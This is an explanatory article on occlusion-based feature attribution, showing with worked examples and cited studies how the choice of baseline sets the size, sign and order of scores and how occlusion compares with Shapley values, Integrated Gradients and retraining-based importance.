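# Occlusion and the choice of baseline in feature attribution

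## How occlusion scores a feature

Occlusion is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It replaces one part of the input with a stand-in value, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Occlusion is model-agnostic, meaning it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so researchers use it mostly on models too large to read directly, such as neural networks.

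Here, a model is a function f fitted to data. It takes an input x and returns a prediction, which may be one number (tomorrow's bicycle rentals) or many (a probability for each of a thousand kinds of object). The input consists of features x₁ to x_d, such as the columns of a table, the patches of an image or the words of a sentence. A feature attribution is a set of numbers, one per feature, that measures how much each feature contributed to one prediction. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) separates local methods, which explain one prediction, from global ones, which describe the whole model or the process behind the data. Occlusion is local, so a feature with a large score on one input can have a score near zero on another.

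The formula is short:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

The value bᵢ is the baseline, which replaces feature i to represent its absence. The person explaining the model chooses the baseline, while everything else in the formula comes from the model and the input.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. If the person invests 1,000 in the first and 50 in the second, the model predicts 1,550. Occluding the first investment with a baseline of zero lowers the prediction to 500, so its score is 1,050. The second investment scores 500. The derivatives give the opposite ranking, with 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, because a derivative measures the return on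 one more unit of money, while an occlusion score measures the effect of the whole holding compared with no holding.

### The grey square

The best-known version of the method comes from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network that scans an image with small learned filters, on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They wanted to know whether the network located the object in a photograph or used only the surroundings to classify it. To test this, they moved a grey square across the photograph and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct category and the category with the highest probability.

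One of their photographs shows a pomeranian with a ball. For most positions of the square, the top category stays "pomeranian". When the square covers the dog's face but leaves the ball visible, the probability of "pomeranian" falls sharply and the top category becomes "tennis ball". The second map is needed to show which category gained, because the fall in probability shows only that the face mattered.

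Zeiler and Fergus also tracked the part of the network's last convolutional layer that responded most strongly to each picture. In their second photograph, of a car, that part responded to the lettering on the bodywork, yet the probability of the correct category fell most when the square covered a wheel. In a third picture, of several objects, the strongest internal response was to faces, while the output depended on a dog. A strong response inside a network is therefore a poor guide to what the output depends on, and occlusion measures the output directly. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that their network does localise objects. Three hand-picked photographs are decent evidence about those photographs, but thin support for a claim about the network in general.

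Before training, Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every picture, so an input of zero to the network represents the average colour, which is close to grey. That may be why later papers usually describe the method as setting features to zero.

### Sliding the window

A single pixel rarely carries much meaning, so on images occlusion normally covers a patch at a time. Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods for the PyTorch framework, implements the procedure like this:

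1. Run the model on the original input and note the output for the category of interest.
2. Place a window of a chosen size in one corner, fill it with the baseline and run the model again. The first output minus the second is the window's score.
3. Shift the window by a chosen step, the stride, and repeat until the windows have covered the whole image.
4. Give each pixel the average score of all the windows that contained it.

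A window of width k and stride s has (L − k)/s + 1 positions along a side of length L, with the fraction rounded up. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 16-pixel square window with a stride of 8 has 27 positions in each direction, or 729 in total. Scoring them all takes 730 model runs, including one on the original image. If the stride is larger than the window's width, some pixels never get a score.

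Averaging scores across overlapping windows makes the map smoother than the measurements behind it. In Captum's example, the input is 4 by 4 and the window is 3 by 3 with a stride of 1, so there are four windows. Each corner pixel lies in only one window, but the four central pixels lie in all four, so they receive identical scores however the model uses each one. More generally, two pixels that are always occluded together get the same score.

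Window size strongly affects the attribution map. Ancona and colleagues occluded the same image with grey patches of several sizes, and only the larger patches produced maps that concentrated on the main subject. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) expected that removing a single pixel would not affect a large image classifier. It had a measurable effect, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was hard to interpret. They settled on windows of 10 by 10 pixels and found that much larger ones blurred the map. They noted that the maps for large windows are not just averages of the maps for small ones. For example, a network can still classify an image correctly when any one pixel of an eye is removed, but fail when the whole eye is removed.

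The same trade-off arises outside photography. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain-wave recordings, replaced 50-sample windows with zeros, moving the window 25 samples at a time. Its rationale was that long windows obscure where the relevant signal is, while short ones may not disrupt a pattern spread over time. It then took absolute values before averaging, which discards the direction of each effect.

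Papers often call occlusion slow. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) reports that it takes up to several hours per image when every pixel gets its own run, whereas gradient-based methods need a single backward pass through the network. Using fewer runs avoids much of that time. One run per pixel on a 224-by-224 image means about 50,000 runs, roughly seventy times as many as the 729 windows above. Zintgraf and colleagues reported 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network, but they tried ten replacements in every window and moved the window one pixel at a time.

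### Positive and negative scores

A positive score means that the output fell when the baseline replaced the original value, so the original value raised the output relative to that baseline, and a negative score means that the output rose. In a classifier, people usually read a positive score as evidence for the category and a negative score as evidence against it. In an example from Zintgraf and colleagues, a cockatoo's face scores positive and parts of its body score negative. They say the network probably treated the white body as evidence for its second choice, "white wolf".

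An occlusion score measured on a probability also depends on the other categories, because probabilities must add up to one. The last step of most classifiers, the softmax, converts each category's raw score into a probability. A category can therefore lose probability either because the evidence for it has weakened or because another category's raw score has risen. Zintgraf and colleagues compared maps based on raw scores with maps based on probabilities, using a picture of an elephant for which the top three categories were all elephant subspecies. The raw-score maps for the three subspecies looked much alike, since the subspecies share most of their visible traits. The probability maps differed and showed that the ears distinguished the subspecies. Both sets of maps are correct for the outputs they describe, so an occlusion score means little unless the reader knows which output was measured.

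### Why the feature needs a replacement

Most models can't run with a feature left out. A network built for 224-by-224 images needs a number in every position, and a formula with twelve inputs can't be evaluated if one is blank. Zintgraf and colleagues trace their method to 2008 work by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who listed three ways around the problem. The first is to mark the feature as unknown, which only a few kinds of classifier allow. The second is to train a new model without it, which is impractical when the features are pixels and the model is a large network. The third is to simulate the feature's absence by replacing its value with others.

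Occlusion simulates a feature's absence in the simplest way, by replacing its value with one fixed value. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) specify what any such simulation must achieve. They define a subset function as one that takes an input and a list of the features that are present, and whose output must not depend on the absent features. If the function also agrees with the original model when every feature is present, it is a subset extension of that model. Replacing absent features with a fixed baseline meets both conditions. Blurring part of an image fails the first, because a blurred mountain is still recognisable as a mountain.

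Many baselines pass both tests, including zero, 17, and the average of the training data. The original model determines the output only when all the features are present, so many different extensions to missing features fit it equally well, and they can give different scores.

### Three choices, 26 methods

Covert and colleagues observed that many explanation methods work by removing features, and that three choices specify each such method: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results for each feature. They fitted 26 existing methods into this scheme. Occlusion sets features to zero, measures the prediction, and removes one feature (or patch) at a time. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) builds on the same three choices but lists occlusion's removal step as "single baseline",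 which is the better description because the formula doesn't require the baseline to be zero.

Several well-known methods differ from occlusion in only one or two of these choices:

| Method | How it removes features | What it measures | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets them to zero | Prediction | Removes one at a time |
| Prediction difference analysis | Averages over values likely given nearby pixels | Prediction | Removes one at a time |
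| CXPlain | Sets them to zero | Error on one prediction | Removes one at a time |
| RISE | Sets them to zero | Prediction | Averages the output over random masks that keep the feature |
| SHAP | Averages over values from the data | Prediction | Shapley value |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | Trains a new model | Error over a dataset | Removes one at a time |

The Shapley value in the SHAP row comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. For a model, it is a feature's average effect over all the orders in which one could switch the features from baseline to actual value. Occlusion measures only the feature's effect when it is switched last, after all the other features have their actual values.

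Occlusion and the Shapley value differ when features interact, meaning that part of the output depends on them jointly. Take f = x₁ × x₂, with both inputs at 1 and both baselines at 0. Occluding either input brings the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1, and the scores add up to 2 although the output changed by only 1 in total. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be switched on. The first input adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each scores one half. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes occlusion as a Shapley estimate from a single combination of features, and says it is unbiased when the covered features are independent of the rest. The claim that it is unbiased seems too strong. In the product example, occlusion would give double the Shapley value even if the two inputs were independent in the data, because the gap comes from the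 model multiplying them.

Occlusion's advantage is that it takes less computation. Covert and colleagues point out that it needs one altered input per feature, while an exact Shapley value needs every subset of features. For 20 features, that is 20 altered inputs against about a million subsets, so in practice Shapley methods rely on sampling.

Integrated Gradients scores features by adding up the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, so it needs access to those gradients and is not model-agnostic. Its scores always sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Ancona and colleagues show that the method is closely related to occlusion. An occlusion score with a zero baseline equals the feature's value times its average gradient as that feature alone moves from zero to its actual value, whereas Integrated Gradients moves all the features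 together. On the product example, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of one half, as the Shapley value does.

LIME removes random groups of features, records the model's output each time, then fits a simple linear model to the results and uses its coefficients as the scores. On images, it fills the removed regions with a default such as grey, so its scores depend on a baseline, as occlusion's do.

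### Retraining without the feature

The last row of the table covers a different method, which trains a new model without the feature. Covert and colleagues call this "feature ablation", but in Captum the same term means substituting a baseline in the existing model, and occlusion is a special case of it. "Leave-one-covariate-out" is the less ambiguous name for the retraining method.

*Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) defines the score of feature j as the average squared difference between the best possible predictions with and without that feature, given all the others. This equals the increase in squared error when predicting without the feature. The score is a global measure, but its contrast with occlusion is easiest to see on a single prediction.

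Suppose a table records the same temperature in two columns, and the fitted model, f = 3x₁, happens to use only the first. When both columns read 20, the prediction is 60. Occlusion with a baseline of zero gives the first column a score of 60 and the second a score of 0. Retraining without the first column produces f = 3x₂, which still predicts 60, so the first column's score under retraining is zero. Retraining without the second column also leaves the prediction at 60, so this method gives both columns a score of zero, even though they contain the only useful variable.

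Real models behave much the same way. The textbook chapter *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* trains a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict bicycle rentals, and temperature ranks among the most important features under retraining. When an exact copy of the temperature column is added, both columns score almost zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman show that in a linear model, the retraining score is the feature's squared coefficient times the share of its variation that the other features cannot predict. For a perfect copy that share is zero, so the score is zero however large the coefficient. They consider the result technically correct but easy to misread.

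Occlusion can also give large scores to features that the model could be retrained without. Ewald and colleagues construct a model f = x₁ − x₂ for data in which x₂ is always a copy of x₁ and the target is unrelated to both. The model returns zero on every real input. At the point (20, 20), however, occluding x₁ with a zero baseline lowers the output to −20, so x₁ scores 20. Occluding x₂ instead gives it a score of −20. Retraining without either column would not reduce accuracy. The occlusion scores describe the function correctly, but they do so using inputs that never occur in the data.

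The two approaches tend to err in opposite directions when features are correlated but not exact copies. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) simulated data from a linear formula with ten features and known coefficients, where two of the features were strongly correlated. It then scored each feature by shuffling its values and measuring how much accuracy the trained model lost, a method similar to occlusion but applied across the whole dataset. With random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above three other features with the same coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20 percent larger. Retraining without one of the pair would instead lower that feature's rank, by the algebra above, because the other can partly replace it.

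The choice of method depends on what one wants to study. Verdinelli and Wasserman want to learn about the population behind the data, and they recommend a version of leave-one-covariate-out despite its trouble with correlation. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* acknowledges that retraining is poorly suited to checking a particular model already in use, because the scores then depend on new models that nobody has deployed.

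## How a fixed baseline sets the size, sign and order of scores

The baseline's effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + c

Replacing xᵢ with bᵢ changes only the term wᵢxᵢ. Every other term, along with the constant c, cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, which leaves:

occlusion score of feature i = wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

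Moving the baseline by one unit therefore changes the score by wᵢ, so the scores of the features with the largest weights are the most sensitive to the choice of baseline.

For f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ at x = (4, 2), the output is 14. With both baselines at 0, x₁ scores 8 and x₂ scores 6. Raising the baseline of x₁ to 3 cuts its score to 2, so x₂ now ranks higher. With baselines of (5, 2), x₁ scores −2 because its baseline is above its actual value. x₂ scores 0 only because it equals its baseline, even though it has the larger weight and contributes 6 of the 14 units of output.

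That last result holds for every model, since replacing a value with itself doesn't change the output. Switching to another attribution method doesn't necessarily avoid it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists "missingness", the requirement that a feature equal to its baseline scores zero, among the axioms that single out the Shapley value.

Even the units of measurement can change a score's sign. Suppose a linear model predicts ten more bicycle rentals for every extra degree Celsius. On a day at −5 °C, a baseline of 0 °C gives temperature a score of −50. If the data are in Fahrenheit instead, the model can make the same predictions, but a baseline of zero now means 0 °F, or about −18 °C, and the score becomes about +128. Leaving the baseline at zero still compares the day with a particular temperature, which depends on how the column was coded.

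When a feature's effect is curved, the sign of its score no longer depends only on which side of the baseline the feature lies. Let f = −(x − 20)² be a model of how well a crop grows at temperature x, with 20 degrees the best. At x = 25 the output is −25. Baselines of 10, 15 and 20 are all below the actual value, but they give scores of +75, 0 and −25. The second score is zero because 15 degrees is as bad for the crop as 25, so a feature can score zero without equalling its baseline.

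### A baseline is also an ordinary value

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, justifies the baseline by analogy with blame, which people assign by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. Ancona and colleagues accept the analogy but point out that the baseline has to come from the model's input space. Any value chosen to represent "absent" can therefore also occur as a genuine value, and the model cannot distinguish the two.

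Suppose a credit model gives each applicant 70 points minus 20 for each past default. An applicant with no defaults gets 70. With a baseline of 0, the default record gets an attribution score of 0, as if it were irrelevant, although the clean record keeps the applicant at 70. With a baseline of 1, the same record gets a score of +20. The model receives 0 both when the applicant has never defaulted and when someone has blanked out the field to simulate its absence. A special code such as −999 wouldn't help if the model was never trained to recognise it, because the formula would treat the code as a number of defaults and give the applicant 20,050 points.

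Zero is nevertheless the usual choice for neural networks, and Ancona and colleagues partly defend it. If a network has no additive constants and all its nonlinear steps map zero to zero, an all-zero input gives an output of exactly zero for every category. They found that the output is often close to zero in other networks too, which makes the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary". This defence suits Integrated Gradients, which starts from the all-zero input, better than occlusion, because a neutral output when every feature is zero is weak evidence of what happens when only one is.

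### When features interact

Now add a product to the linear example, so that f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₁x₂. At x = (4, 2) the three terms are 8, 6 and 8, and the output is 22. With a baseline of (0, 0), the occlusion scores are:

- x₁: f(4, 2) − f(0, 2) = 22 − 6 = 16
- x₂: f(4, 2) − f(4, 0) = 22 − 8 = 14

With a baseline of (3, 0), occluding x₁ lowers the output to 18, so x₁ scores 4 while x₂ still scores 14, which reverses their order. With a baseline of (5, 2), occluding x₁ raises the output to 26, so x₁ scores −4, and x₂ scores 0.

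At this input, the score of x₁ is 4(4 − b₁) and the score of x₂ is 7(2 − b₂). These have the same form as the linear formula, but the product of x₁ and x₂ raises the weight of x₁ from 2 to 4, because x₂ is 2, and the weight of x₂ from 3 to 7, because x₁ is 4. With b₂ at 0, the two scores tie when b₁ is 0.5, which is not a special value in the model or the input. x₁ ranks first for any lower b₁, and x₂ ranks first for any higher b₁ up to x₁'s actual value.

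### Why the scores need not add up

Occlusion scores do not always sum to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), that difference is 22, but the scores sum to 30. The excess of 8 is the product term, which both scores include in full, as in the simpler product example earlier.

Replacing the features one at a time until the input becomes the baseline also shows the problem. Replacing x₁ and then x₂ takes the output from 22 to 6 to 0, which attributes 16 to x₁ and 6 to x₂. Replacing x₂ and then x₁ takes it from 22 to 8 to 0, which attributes 14 to x₂ and 8 to x₁. The attributions in each sequence add up to 22. Occlusion gives x₁ the 16 from the first sequence and x₂ the 14 from the second.

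*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) addresses the same problem in bank forecasting, where analysts want to know which changed inputs moved a forecast away from the previous run. Analysts usually replace the inputs one at a time, which the paper calls a walk. A walk accounts for the whole change exactly, but the order of replacement can materially alter how much of the change is attributed to each input. The paper therefore averages over all orders, which gives the Shapley value. In the example, x₁ gets 12, the average of 16 and 8, and x₂ gets 10, the average of 6 and 14.

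Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, had already applied this idea to single predictions. Gevaert and Saeys set out a theorem from game theory that explains why some averaging of this kind is needed. It covers all methods that score a feature by a weighted average of its effects when different sets of the other features are switched on. The scores are guaranteed to sum to the full difference only if the weights correspond to some probability distribution over the orders in which features are switched on. Occlusion doesn't meet this condition because it scores every feature as if it were switched on last, and each order has only one last feature.

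Adding up correctly doesn't remove the dependence on the baseline, though. With a baseline of (3, 0), the Shapley values change from 12 and 10 to 3 and 13, which reverses the order just as occlusion did:

| Baseline | f(b) | Occlusion scores (x₁, x₂) | Sum of occlusion scores | f(x) − f(b) | Shapley values (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 16, 14 | 30 | 22 | 12, 10 |
| (3, 0) | 6 | 4, 14 | 18 | 16 | 3, 13 |
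| (5, 2) | 26 | −4, 0 | −4 | −4 | −4, 0 |

A feature's occlusion score depends only on that feature's own baseline, while its Shapley value can depend on the baselines of all the features. In both of the top two rows, the baseline of x₂ is 0 and its occlusion score is 14. Its Shapley value rises from 10 to 13 because it averages the effect of switching on x₂ in two cases, with x₁ switched on and with x₁ at its baseline, and the baseline of x₁ rises from 0 to 3.

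Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, describe the baseline as the only setting that Shapley values require. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Shapley values computed with a fixed baseline are highly sensitive to that baseline, and tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, so the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the result.

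Integrated Gradients scores also add up correctly and also depend on the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applied the method to 500 photographs with three baselines and graded the resulting maps with DiffID, a measure on which higher is better. An all-zero image gave 0.156, an image of average colour gave 0.272 and a blurred copy of the photograph gave 0.304, so changing only the baseline nearly doubled the grade. Grades for the paper's own method, which follows a different path from baseline to input, ranged only from 0.314 to 0.345. DiffID grades don't show how the maps themselves differed.

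### The general rule

The example generalises to any number of features through a functional decomposition, which splits the output into a separate piece for each feature and each group of features. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, build one around a baseline. They set a group of features to their actual values and everything else to the baseline, then subtract all the pieces that belong to smaller groups within it. For two features, that gives:

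- main effect of x₁ = f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, b₂)
- main effect of x₂ = f(b₁, x₂) − f(b₁, b₂)
- interaction = f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, x₂) + f(b₁, b₂)

These pieces and the output at the baseline always sum to f(x). In the running example, the main effect of x₁ is (2 + b₂)(x₁ − b₁), the main effect of x₂ is (3 + b₁)(x₂ − b₂), and the interaction is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂). With a baseline of (0, 0), they are 8, 6 and 8. With a baseline of (3, 0), they are 2, 12 and 2, and with a baseline of (5, 2), they are −4, 0 and 0. Even the interaction depends on the baseline, although the coefficient on x₁x₂ is 1 throughout.

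Fumagalli and colleagues show that many attribution methods differ only in what they do with these pieces:

- occlusion score = the feature's main effect + the whole of every interaction that includes it
- Shapley value = the feature's main effect + an equal share of every interaction that includes it

The members of an interaction get equal shares because the interaction vanishes when any one of them is at its baseline, which makes each as necessary as the others. Gevaert and Saeys give the standard proof that a rule must divide the interaction equally if it treats interchangeable members alike and its shares add up to the exact total.

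*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the rule with a model that recognises study rooms. Its output is 3 if there is a book, plus 2 if there is also a desk and a lamp, for a total of 5. Against a baseline in which all three are absent, occlusion gives the book 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2, which add up to 9. The Shapley value splits the interaction of 2 equally among the three objects, so the book gets about 3.67 and the desk and lamp about 0.67 each. In general, occlusion counts an interaction among k features k times, so its scores add up to f(x) − f(b) plus k − 1 times each interaction. Here the excess is 2 × 2 = 4.

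The choice between these rules can change a feature's sign even when the baseline stays the same. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The classifier rated it 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.54 at the baseline. The main effect of "but" was negative, while its Shapley value and occlusion score were positive because it had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". That makes sense, since "but" on its own hints at a reservation, and after "bad" it suggests that something better is coming.

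### Where Integrated Gradients differs

If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it has no interactions, so occlusion, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients all reduce to the main effects and agree. The functions don't have to be linear. Ancona and colleagues prove that when the model is linear and the baseline is zero, several other methods agree as well, including Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to it. Gradient × Input has no baseline to set, but in a linear model it returns wᵢxᵢ, so it compares every feature with zero whether or not zero is a sensible comparison.

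When features interact, Integrated Gradients divides each interaction among them in proportion to their exponents. Deng and colleagues show this by expanding the model as a Taylor series around the baseline. In the running example, both features in the product have exponent 1, so the interaction is divided equally and the scores match the Shapley values of 12 and 10. For f = x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), occlusion gives each feature 1, the Shapley value gives each one half, and Integrated Gradients gives two thirds to x₁ and one third to x₂.

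Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful attribution. A feature should receive all of its own main effect, an interaction should go only to the features involved in it, and the shares of an interaction should add up to the whole. Occlusion violates the third principle, while the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients satisfy all three. But the principles don't specify how to divide an interaction among its members, so they don't determine whether x₁ should receive a half or two thirds in the last example.

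Ancona and colleagues (2019) note that Integrated Gradients computes a version of the Shapley value designed for games with infinitely many players, each of whom contributes a negligible amount. They doubt how well that assumption fits a model with a limited number of features, some of which matter a lot individually. The Shapley value seems the more natural choice when a feature is either present or absent, while the straight-line path of Integrated Gradients is easier to defend when a feature can grow gradually from its baseline.

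### When either feature is enough

Interactions can also be negative, in which case the occlusion scores add up to less than the effect of removing the features together. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. With each feature coded 1 for present and 0 for absent, this is f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. When both are present, occluding either one with a baseline of 0 leaves the output at 1, so both score zero, although occluding both would lower the output to 0.

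In the decomposition, each feature has a main effect of 1 and the interaction is −1, so occlusion gives each feature 1 − 1 = 0. The Shapley value subtracts only half the interaction and gives each feature one half. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) uses a small network of this kind to argue against both occlusion and plain gradients, since changing either input from 1 to 0 has no effect on the output. The paper proposes DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer and can assign credit even where the gradient is zero.

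Here either feature is enough for the model, so occlusion gives credit to neither, whereas in the earlier example of the duplicated temperature column it gave full credit to the one copy that the model used. A low occlusion score therefore doesn't show that a feature would still be dispensable if other features were also removed.

Occluding the two features together solves the problem for this pair, because the joint score is 1. In general, a group's score counts each member's main effect once, and also counts once every interaction that involves any member. In the running example with a baseline of (0, 0), the joint score is 8 + 6 + 8 = 22. However, an interaction between a member and a feature outside the group still counts in full, so the scores of different groups can overlap, as the scores of single features can.

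Ancona and colleagues found what looks like this kind of redundancy in a network that recognises handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space inside the ring, while occlusion did not. To compare the two maps, they set pixels to the baseline one at a time, from the highest score down, and tracked the output. Following the occlusion ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. They suggest that no single pixel in the empty space matters much while its neighbours are still empty, and that the output drops once several have been replaced.

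The pixel coding also affects the scores. Background pixels were coded as −1 and pen strokes as 1, so the baseline of 0 turned each occluded pixel mid-grey. If the background had been coded as 0, every background pixel would have equalled its baseline and scored zero under both methods, as black pixels do under a black baseline.

Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n, which holds if the scores of any n features sum to the change in output when those n features are all set to the baseline. Occlusion satisfies it for n = 1 by definition, and Integrated Gradients satisfies it when n is the total number of features. A method that satisfied it for every n would give scores that are right for every group of features at once, but Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compare can do this unless the model is linear on the task, because one score per feature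 cannot record how features interact. In the running example, a method would have to give x₁ a score of 16 and x₂ a score of 14 to be right about each alone, but those scores are wrong for the pair.

They also measured how far real networks depart from this ideal. For each input, they drew a hundred random groups of each size and correlated the sum of each group's scores with the actual change in output. For occlusion, the correlation fell steadily as the groups grew in every experiment. How much this matters depends on the model, and models with the same accuracy can differ. They trained two networks to classify film reviews, both with 87.3 percent accuracy. In the shallower one, each word contributed almost independently of its context, so all the methods agreed and their scores predicted the effect of removing groups of almost any size. The methods disagreed on the other, a recurrent network,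 which processes words in sequence and multiplies signals together.

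## Matching the baseline to the question

The size, sign and order of the scores all depend on the baseline. Often no single baseline is correct, because each one gives scores for a different comparison. The analyst has to decide which comparison is of interest and then find a baseline that makes it.

This view draws on research into how people explain things to each other. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) relies on Miller's survey of that research, which found that people explain an event relative to another event that did not happen. An explanation therefore answers the question "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is called the foil. In feature attribution, P is the model's output for the input, f(x), and Q is its output at the baseline, f(b). Shapley values and Integrated Gradients produce scores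 that add up to f(x) − f(b), so together the scores explain why the model's output was f(x) rather than f(b).

Occlusion fits this reading less well. It replaces one feature at a time, so each score has its own foil, the output when only that feature is set to its baseline value. If a loan applicant earns 30,000 and the baseline income is 50,000, the income score explains why the model gave this output rather than the one it would give if the same applicant earned 50,000.

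Occlusion is useful to someone who wants to act on an explanation because it measures the effect of changing one input to its baseline. If income has an occlusion score of −0.2, raising income to the baseline and changing nothing else would raise the model's output by 0.2. Kumar and colleagues object that a Shapley value doesn't correspond to any specific action, because it averages the effect of that change with many other effects.

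But the score doesn't measure the effect of a larger or smaller change. Kumar and colleagues use the function f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², which reaches its maximum of 2 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, where the output is 1, an input of x = 1 gets a score of 1. Any further increase in x lowers the output, so the positive score doesn't mean that a higher x would be better still.

Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people want credit shared among all the causes. Their example is a species of beetle that grows longer wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people prefer to cite a necessary cause, here the temperature, over a replaceable one, such as either mutation when the beetle has both. Suppose a model outputs 1 for long wings, all three causes are present, and the baseline for each is its absence. Occlusion gives the temperature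 a score of 1 and each mutation 0, which matches the preference Lipton described. The Shapley value gives the temperature two thirds and each mutation one sixth. Occlusion's zeros are reasonable if one wants to know what the outcome depended on, though they may look like a defect to someone who wants to divide credit.

### Choosing references deliberately

Many attribution methods use a baseline meant to carry no information, such as a black image. Merrick and Taly argue in *The Explanation Game* (2019) that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference inputs deliberately, instead of treating them as an implementation detail. Any input can serve as a reference, as long as one interprets the scores relative to it.

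Merrick and Taly base their argument on cognitive psychology, where several studies suggest that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. What counts as normal depends on who is asking, and the comparison should be relevant to the case. If grading software gives a student's work a B+, Merrick and Taly would compare it with work that received an A−, the next grade up. Comparing it with all submissions would include failing work, so the attribution scores would partly explain why the student passed rather than why the work didn't get an A−.

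They tested the idea on loan data from Lending Club, with a model that predicts the risk of default from five features. They assumed a cutoff that accepts 15 percent of applications and examined a high-income applicant whose score of 0.28 was too high for acceptance. They calculated Shapley values for this applicant twice, averaging first over references from all applications and then over references from accepted applications only:

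| Feature | Compared with all applications (average output 0.14) | Compared with accepted applications (average output 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts rank first in both columns, so choosing the baseline deliberately didn't change the main finding. But three features that scored zero in the first column together account for about a third of the gap between this applicant and the accepted ones. They probably scored zero because most of the references in the first comparison were also rejected applications. An applicant who wants to know what separated them from successful applicants needs the second column.

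Kumar and colleagues note that when the foil is an average, there may be no possible input for which the model gives that output, so it may not be an outcome anyone would have expected. Using a single accepted application as the foil avoids this problem, but the scores then also depend on which application one picks.

### Four baselines for one climate prediction

In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) explained one prediction with four baselines. Their data came from 80 runs of the climate model CESM2, covering 1850 to 2100. The runs share the same outside influences, such as greenhouse gases, but their natural fluctuations differ. For example, an El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, can occur in different years in different runs.

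The network receives a 10,512-pixel map of one year's average surface temperatures from a single run and has to predict that year's global average temperature across all 80 runs. Averaging over the runs largely cancels the natural fluctuations, so the network must detect the effect of the outside influences in a map that also contains those fluctuations. It has only two hidden layers, with eight and five neurons. After training on 70 runs, it predicted the other ten with an average error of about 0.07 °C.

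For the 2022 map from one of the runs, the network predicted 15.4 °C, almost exactly the true value. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this prediction with Integrated Gradients and with Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by working backwards through a neural network. With both methods, the pixel scores add up to 15.4 °C minus the network's output at the baseline:

| Baseline map | Output at the baseline | Sum of the scores | What the scores explain |
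|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Why the prediction was 15.4 °C rather than freezing |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Why 2022 was warmer than 1850–1880 |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Why 2022 was cooler than 2025 |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Why 2022 was cooler than the end of the century |

With the zero baseline, most of the important pixels lie between 55°S and 55°N. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet above freezing. That is correct, but it explains little about global warming.

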